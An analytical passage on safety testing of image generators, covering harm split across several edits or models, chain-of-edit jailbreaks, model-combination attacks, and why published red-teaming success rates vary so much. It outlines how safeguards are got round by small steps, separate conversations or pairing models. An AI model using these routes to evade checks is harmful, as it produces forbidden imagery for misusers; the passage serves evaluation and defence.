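A prompt check that processes each request separately can miss harm that depends on several requests together, even if it classifies each one correctly. Making the check more accurate won't help, because the missing information is in the other requests. Checking each input picture separately has the same limitation.

Checking the finished picture helps here because it looks the same whether the user asked for it in one step or four. This may be why GPT-5 failed only 4.9 points more often on UniSAFE's multi-turn task than on text-to-image. But the picture of the mayor might pass as a news photograph, and an image check would need the original photographs and the user's instructions to detect the fabrication.

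Wang, Gao and colleagues found that four commercial services that had refused harmful requests often fulfilled them as a series of smaller edits (*Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, 2024). They concluded that the safeguards focused on the current message instead of the whole conversation, and on the request instead of the picture it would produce.

Wang and colleagues also tested a defense in which each model described the picture it was about to make and decided whether it was safe. This stopped 93 to 100 percent of 40 cases that had got past all four services. Asking only for a description stopped 0 to 55 percent, so the defense depended on the explicit safety decision. The sample contained no harmless edits, so the test can't measure over-refusal. Writing a description before every picture also takes extra time.

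### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

The problem extends beyond a single conversation. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that testing models one at a time can't establish that they are safe together. Some harmful tasks combine a difficult but innocent part with an easy but harmful one. A strong model with good safeguards will do the innocent part, and a weaker model with few safeguards can do the harmful part.

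Let r(o) be 1 if an output o is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose that model A produces a picture from a request x and model B edits it. Then:

**r(A(x)) = 0 for every x does not guarantee that r(B(A(x))) = 0**

Model A is safe because it refuses harmful requests, while model B may seem safe because it lacks the skill to do the whole task. Together they can combine A's skill with B's willingness to comply. The less capable open models in UniSAFE could be mistaken for safe in the same way as B, since a model that fails at a harmful task alone may succeed with help.

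The team tested this with DALL·E 3 and an older open generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, by trying to produce realistic nude pictures of people in 300 described scenes. The combination succeeded 14, 30 and 54 percent of the time across three types of scene, compared with at most 4, 2 and 12 percent, respectively, for either model alone. DALL·E 3 only had to supply harmless pictures. In a similar test with computer code, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced working code with a deliberate security flaw 43 percent of the time, while neither exceeded about 3 percent alone.

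For everyday scenes, an ordinary photograph could probably replace DALL·E 3's image, which would make the strong model less important than these figures suggest. Jones and colleagues partly addressed this by including scenes that are hard to photograph, such as lunch in space, and the combination succeeded on 30 percent of those. It is also hard to see what DALL·E 3 should have done differently, since it would be useless if it refused to make harmless pictures because someone might later alter them.

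A provider that runs both the chat model and the image generator can check the final picture before anyone receives it, but it loses that control when the user takes the picture elsewhere. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers red-team combinations of models and repeat their safety evaluations as other companies release new models.

### Checking the whole conversation

The obvious way to catch harm spread over several steps is to check every message, input picture and intermediate result. Uni-SafeBench provides some evidence that more information helps. Its automated judge agreed with people 79.9 percent of the time when it saw only the edited pictures, and 93.0 percent when it also received a summary of what the user was trying to do.

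More context can also cause false alarms. Someone who discussed a murder mystery an hour ago may now want a picture of a kitchen knife for a cookbook. Yang and colleagues found a related effect with harmless pictures whose subjects resembled forbidden ones. Gemini blocked 14.0 percent of acceptable edits in the main test and 3.6 percent on ordinary photographs, while GPT blocked 11.5 and 0.7 percent. Some of the difference arises because the main test included requests to hide content in unsafe pictures.

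The computing cost grows quickly if the check rereads everything at each turn. For a conversation of n turns with k tokens each, the total is:

**tokens read = k × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2**

In a conversation with 20 turns of 500 tokens each, a check that reads only the latest turn processes 10,000 tokens in total, while one that rereads the full history at every turn processes 105,000, and pictures add more. To reduce this, a provider can reuse some of the earlier computation or run the full check only when the user requests an image. For a series of edits, it could compare the first picture with the latest one and read the instructions in between, which would catch a large change made in small steps without processing every intermediate picture.

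A safety check could use even less compute by comparing the output with a summary of the request. Uni-SafeBench's judge uses one model to write a short statement of the harmful intent and another to compare that statement with the output. But the benchmark gives the first model the category of harm to look for. A deployed check wouldn't have that information, and a summary written without it could omit the detail that makes a request dangerous.

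The loss of privacy depends on where the information goes. The chat model already receives the whole conversation, so an automated check that reads it once and keeps nothing exposes little more to the provider. Users lose more privacy if the provider stores conversations for later comparison or lets human reviewers read flagged ones, since a chat about a family photograph may include names, illnesses or an address. If different companies run the chat model and the image generator, a full-history check by the image generator's company would require sending it private messages it otherwise wouldn't receive.

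Even checking the full conversation may not catch a forbidden image made through a series of edits, because a user can spread the edits across separate conversations or make the last one with another company's product. Linking a user's conversations would let a provider catch some of these cases, but the provider would have to keep longer records on every user, including the great majority who never ask for anything forbidden.

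## How reliable published red-teaming figures are

Published attack success rates for image generators range from 0 to 100 percent, sometimes for the same method. One red-teaming method produced a forbidden image with every prompt on an open generator and with none on DALL·E 3. Both results can be correct, but neither alone is a good guide to how safe image generators are.

The best evidence on why the rates differ so much comes from an audit that White Circle published in September 2026. Its researchers repeated earlier red-teaming methods, labeled about 1,300 pictures by hand, checked automated judges against those labels, and ran a new method of their own on commercial systems. White Circle's *AI Safety for Creative Tools* advertises testing and protection for generative AI, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that image generators are unsafe and that its own tests find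 more than other people's.

### What counts as a success

Suppose testers write N prompts and send each one k times. They can report either of two rates:

**rate per attempt = attempts that gave a forbidden picture ÷ (N × k)**

**rate per prompt = prompts that gave at least one forbidden picture ÷ N**

If every attempt has the same independent chance q of success, the two are related by:

**rate per prompt = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ**

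If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that a prompt succeeds at least once is 3 percent after three attempts, 26 percent after 30 and 63 percent after 100. One of the earlier methods that White Circle repeated could make up to 100 requests for each starting prompt and typically stopped after about 30, so its success rate can't be compared with that of a test that tries each prompt once.

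White Circle sent each prompt three times and counted the prompt as a success if any of the three pictures broke the rules. For nudity, its highest human-confirmed success rate on the three main commercial generators was about 13 percent of prompts. If the attempts were independent, about 4.5 percent of individual attempts would have succeeded, because 1 − (1 − 0.045)³ ≈ 0.13.

The true rate per attempt is probably higher than 4.5 percent, because some prompts work much better than others and a prompt that gives three forbidden pictures still counts only once. It can be at most 13 percent, which would happen if all three attempts succeeded whenever one did.

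Testers also differ on whether to count blocked requests. Counting them lowered DALL·E 3's failure rate from 68 to about 52 percent in Liu and colleagues' 2024 study of pictures with signs.

The definition of a violation varies too. White Circle lists a Coca-Cola advertisement featuring Beyoncé as an example of a copyright violation. OpenAI ended its blanket block on pictures of adult public figures in 2025, so a judge applying its policy might accept the same picture.

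### The same method on a better-protected system

White Circle retested three earlier methods on the same kind of open image generators that the methods' inventors had used. It measured success rates of 92 to 100 percent, compared with the published 96 to 100 percent. On DALL·E 3, all three methods had a success rate of zero.

The most likely cause of that drop is that DALL·E 3 had better protection than the open generators. Providers also fix known weaknesses without announcing it, so a method that relies on particular examples may stop working. The choice of judge can't explain the drop, because the methods' own judges also found no successes on DALL·E 3. Bad copies of the methods are an unlikely explanation too, because although White Circle had to rebuild parts of two of them, the rebuilt versions worked nearly as well as the originals on open generators.

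In a more controlled test, White Circle put OpenAI's moderation tool in front of an open generator and changed only the score at which the tool blocked sexual content. It then tried a fourth method, one that learns from its earlier results:

| Moderation setting | Requests | Pictures the judge counted as violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (cutoff 0.85) | 1,444 | 51 | 3.5% |
| Strict (cutoff 0.05) | 1,550 | 3 | 0.2% |

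The stricter setting cut the attack success rate by a factor of about 18. It also left the method only three successes to learn from, so the method could hardly improve. But a cutoff of 0.05 would probably also block many harmless requests, which the attack success rate doesn't count.

### Judges that fail in opposite ways

Most red-teaming studies use an automated judge because people can't label thousands of pictures quickly. White Circle compared several common judges with human labels on 189 DALL·E 3 pictures from tests for nudity. People had labeled 53 as explicit violations and the other 136 as harmless, weak or borderline.

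The last two columns are worked out from the published precision and recall, so some of the counts are approximate:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Violations caught, of 53 | Other pictures flagged, of 136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, an open nudity detector | 67% | 8% | 4 | 2 |
| InternVL2, an open vision model | 35% | 79% | 42 | about 78 |
| A detector from an earlier red-teaming study | 28% | 100% | 53 | at least 133 |
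| Gemini 2.5 Flash with White Circle's written criteria | 67% | 70% | 37 | 18 |

NudeNet missed 49 of the 53 violations, so a study that relied on it could make a weak system look safe. InternVL2 caught most of the violations but also flagged more than half of the other pictures. The third judge caught every violation, but only because it flagged nearly every picture, so its flags did not help identify the violations.

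Accuracy alone can hide these problems. NudeNet scored higher than InternVL2, agreeing with people on about 73 percent of the pictures compared with about 53 percent, but a judge that approved every picture would have scored 72 percent.

Leng (2026) compared three other judges with the consensus of human raters on 400 images and found agreement of 59.0, 73.5 and 89.2 percent. The best and worst judges must have disagreed on at least 30 percent of the images, so two studies that each used one of them could report very different success rates for the same images.

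A judge that works on one system may fail on another. White Circle found that a popular detector based on CLIP caught 95 percent of violations in pictures from Leonardo.ai, a commercial service, but only 11 percent in pictures from DALL·E 3. DALL·E 3's own image check had probably already removed the most obvious violations, leaving those that are hardest to detect. A study of a commercial generator therefore can't rely on a judge tested only on pictures from an open one.

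### How judge errors change the success rate

The effect of a judge's mistakes on the measured rate depends on how common real violations are:

**measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)**

If 1 percent of pictures break the rules, and a judge catches 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, the measured violation rate is 0.8 + 4.95 = 5.75 percent. That is nearly six times the true rate, and most of the pictures counted as successful attacks are harmless.

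Suppose another judge catches only 8 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other pictures. The measured rate is 1.07 percent, close to the true rate of 1 percent, even though more than nine in ten of the flagged pictures are mistakes. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

Red-teaming methods that learn from the judge's scores can make these errors worse. They try more of whatever scored well, so they may end up producing harmless pictures that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. White Circle thinks that this problem, badly calibrated judges, and methods that worked only near their starting examples are among the main reasons studies have reported success rates of 30 to 50 percent on well-protected systems. When it re-tested earlier methods with its own judge and human review, success rates were near zero, compared with published rates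 of up to about 30 percent.

Even with a good judge, the measured success rate depends on the cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 582 pictures, 216 of them explicit, on a scale from 0 to 1. A cutoff of 0.7 caught 84 percent of the explicit pictures with 70 percent precision, while a cutoff of 0.8 caught only 39 percent with 95 percent precision. Raising the cutoff reduced the number of flagged pictures from about 260 to about 90, which would have lowered the success rate from 45 percent to 15 percent.

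GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each refused or failed to judge more than 40 percent of the 582 pictures. If testers count unjudged pictures as safe, or leave them out, they may miss the worst violations. Averaging several models' verdicts, as UniSAFE did, reduces the influence of any one model but doesn't remove mistakes that the models share.

### White Circle's own results

White Circle used Gemini to find likely violations and had people confirm them. Its main tests covered nudity, which every provider in the study prohibited and annotators found easier to judge than the other categories.

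The tests had two stages. In the first, of up to 2,500 requests per system, the method changed its approach in response to earlier results. In the second, of up to 1,500 requests, it reused what had worked best. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one violation in three attempts:

| System | First stage, Gemini's count | First stage, confirmed by people | Second stage, Gemini's count | Second stage, confirmed by people |
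|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.8% | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 10.3% | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.1% | 40.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

Human review cut the second-stage rates by 35 to 45 percent, even though White Circle had chosen its judge carefully. The figures may still leave out violations that Gemini missed, because people may have reviewed only the pictures it flagged.

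The 13.3 percent rate is for DALL·E 3, which OpenAI retired in May 2026. GPT-Image-2, the newest OpenAI generator in the study, had a rate of 3.3 percent. Both rates come from the second stage, after the first had shown what worked. Across both stages, the confirmed rates were roughly 8 percent for DALL·E 3 and 2 percent for GPT-Image-2.

White Circle gave no margins of error for the commercial systems. At three attempts per prompt, 1,500 requests cover at most 500 prompts, so a 3.3 percent success rate means about 16 prompts succeeded. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate between about 2 and 5 percent, and the uncertainty is larger than that because many prompts shared the same approach. When White Circle repeated its method on an open test system, the rate varied from 3.7 to 5.6 percent between runs.

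### Other kinds of forbidden content

The ranking of the three main systems changes with the category:

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, second stage | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate or dehumanizing content | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

Google's generator did better than DALL·E 3 on nudity and far worse on self-injury, so an overall success rate would depend heavily on how many prompts the testers included from each category. The rows also aren't directly comparable, because White Circle made different numbers of requests and used a different model to write the DALL·E 3 prompts for self-injury and graphic violence.

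Apart from the nudity row and DALL·E 3's 0.9 percent for self-injury, people didn't confirm every success. White Circle estimated those rates from a sample:

**adjusted rate = Gemini's success rate × Gemini's precision**

Gemini counted 54.9 percent of the graphic violence prompts on Nano Banana 2 as successes, but only 38 percent of the pictures it flagged in the sample were explicit violations. Multiplying the two figures gives an adjusted rate of 20.9 percent.

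This correction is better than accepting Gemini's verdicts, but it is rough. It applies the precision measured on single pictures to prompts that each produced three. If Gemini flags two or three pictures from one prompt, the chance that at least one is a real violation is higher than the single-picture precision, so the adjusted rate may be too low. The correction also doesn't add back the violations that Gemini missed. For hate and suicide on the two newer systems, the precision figures come from one person's labels on 60 pictures per test, only 30 of which scored above the cutoff.

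### How far to trust the human labels

White Circle's annotators were on the team that wrote the study. They sorted pictures into three groups (no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit) without a detailed guide, while Gemini had detailed written criteria. Some of Gemini's apparent errors may therefore reflect a difference in standards.

The team measured agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

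**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

κ measures how much annotators agree, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For nudity, κ was moderate, between 0.46 and 0.57 depending on the system. On DALL·E 3 pictures, it was 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.24 for hate. In some of the violent pictures, annotators had to decide whether a red liquid was blood. The same ambiguity allows a prompt check and an image generator to handle the same words differently.

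Annotator agreement on hate was low, so the 32.9 percent for DALL·E 3 could change considerably with other annotators. The nudity results are more reliable, and annotator disagreement alone could hardly explain the large differences between judges. The comparison between White Circle's method and its competitors would be more convincing if outside annotators rated the pictures without knowing which method had produced each one.

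White Circle also optimized its method against Gemini's scores, so the method may have exploited Gemini's errors. Six other models agreed with Gemini on 75 to 84 percent of the 582 pictures, which is some reassurance, but the human labels are the stronger check because different models can make the same mistakes.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

OpenAI reported that its system let through an unsafe picture for 1.09 to 1.64 percent of prompts in its September 2026 test, depending on the generator. White Circle's 13 percent measures something different, so it does not contradict OpenAI's result.

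OpenAI used a fixed test, in which the prompts don't change in response to the results. Such a test is good for comparing two versions of a product because both are given the same prompts. But a provider may gradually improve its safeguards against the kinds of prompts in its own test.

White Circle used an adaptive test, in which earlier results influence later attempts. This gives a better idea than a fixed set of prompts of what a persistent person could achieve with a given number of requests, but it is less suitable for comparing systems because each one faces different prompts. A low success rate doesn't establish that a system is safe, since the method may have searched badly.

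The two companies' figures match most closely for GPT-Image-2, the generator behind ChatGPT Images 2.0. In White Circle's second stage, 3.3 percent of prompts produced explicit nudity at least once in three attempts, or about 1.1 percent per attempt if the attempts were independent. In OpenAI's test, Images 2.0 let through unsafe pictures for 2.07 percent of sexual prompts, with one result per prompt.

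OpenAI's fixed test therefore gave a higher rate per attempt than White Circle's test, although the 13 percent and 1 percent figures suggest the opposite. But the comparison is too uncertain to show that White Circle's test was easier. OpenAI's percentages are consistent with a set of 193 sexual prompts. If the set was that size, 2.07 percent is only four pictures, and sampling error would allow a true rate between about 1 and 5 percent. OpenAI may also count sexual pictures that White Circle would have labeled borderline, and it labeled pictures automatically, while White Circle used people.

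Neither company's figure estimates how often ordinary users see forbidden pictures. OpenAI states that it designed its prompts to be challenging and that they don't represent normal traffic. It has also moved from checking pictures against a list of categories toward judging whether they would do real harm. That may be a better standard, but a change in the published rate from one year to the next could come from the change in grading.

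The two tests may also have covered different parts of the system. White Circle tested GPT-Image-2 with moderation set to "auto", an option in OpenAI's developer interface, so its requests may have skipped the chat model. OpenAI describes its own test as covering the safety system end to end. The route can affect the results, since chat-model refusals reduced unsafe results in OpenAI's GPT-4o tests.

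DALL·E 3 was a partial exception because its developer interface also rewrote prompts. Testers can't assume that developer interfaces work the same way for every model, even from one company.

### What a report needs to state

To compare two systems, a reader needs to know at least the following about each test:

- The exact model, the date, the moderation setting, and whether requests went through a chatbot or straight to the image generator.
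- The rules that defined a violation, with separate results and numbers of prompts for each category.
- The number of attempts per prompt, the total number of requests, and whether blocked requests count in the denominator.
- Whether the prompts were fixed or changed in response to earlier results, and how many practice requests came before the ones in the reported rate.
- The judge's precision and recall on pictures from the system under test, and how the testers handled pictures that the judge refused to assess.
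- Who labeled the pictures, how often they agreed, and whether they knew which system or method had produced each one.
- A margin of error based on the number of prompts, plus results from repeated runs if the method is adaptive.
- The share of similar but permitted requests that the same system refused.

A usable summary for GPT-Image-2 would be "At the default moderation setting, after up to 2,500 practice requests, 3.3 percent of prompts produced, within three attempts, at least one picture that the study's authors confirmed as explicit nudity." To judge whether that is a good result, a reader would also need to know how many permitted pictures the same setting blocked.
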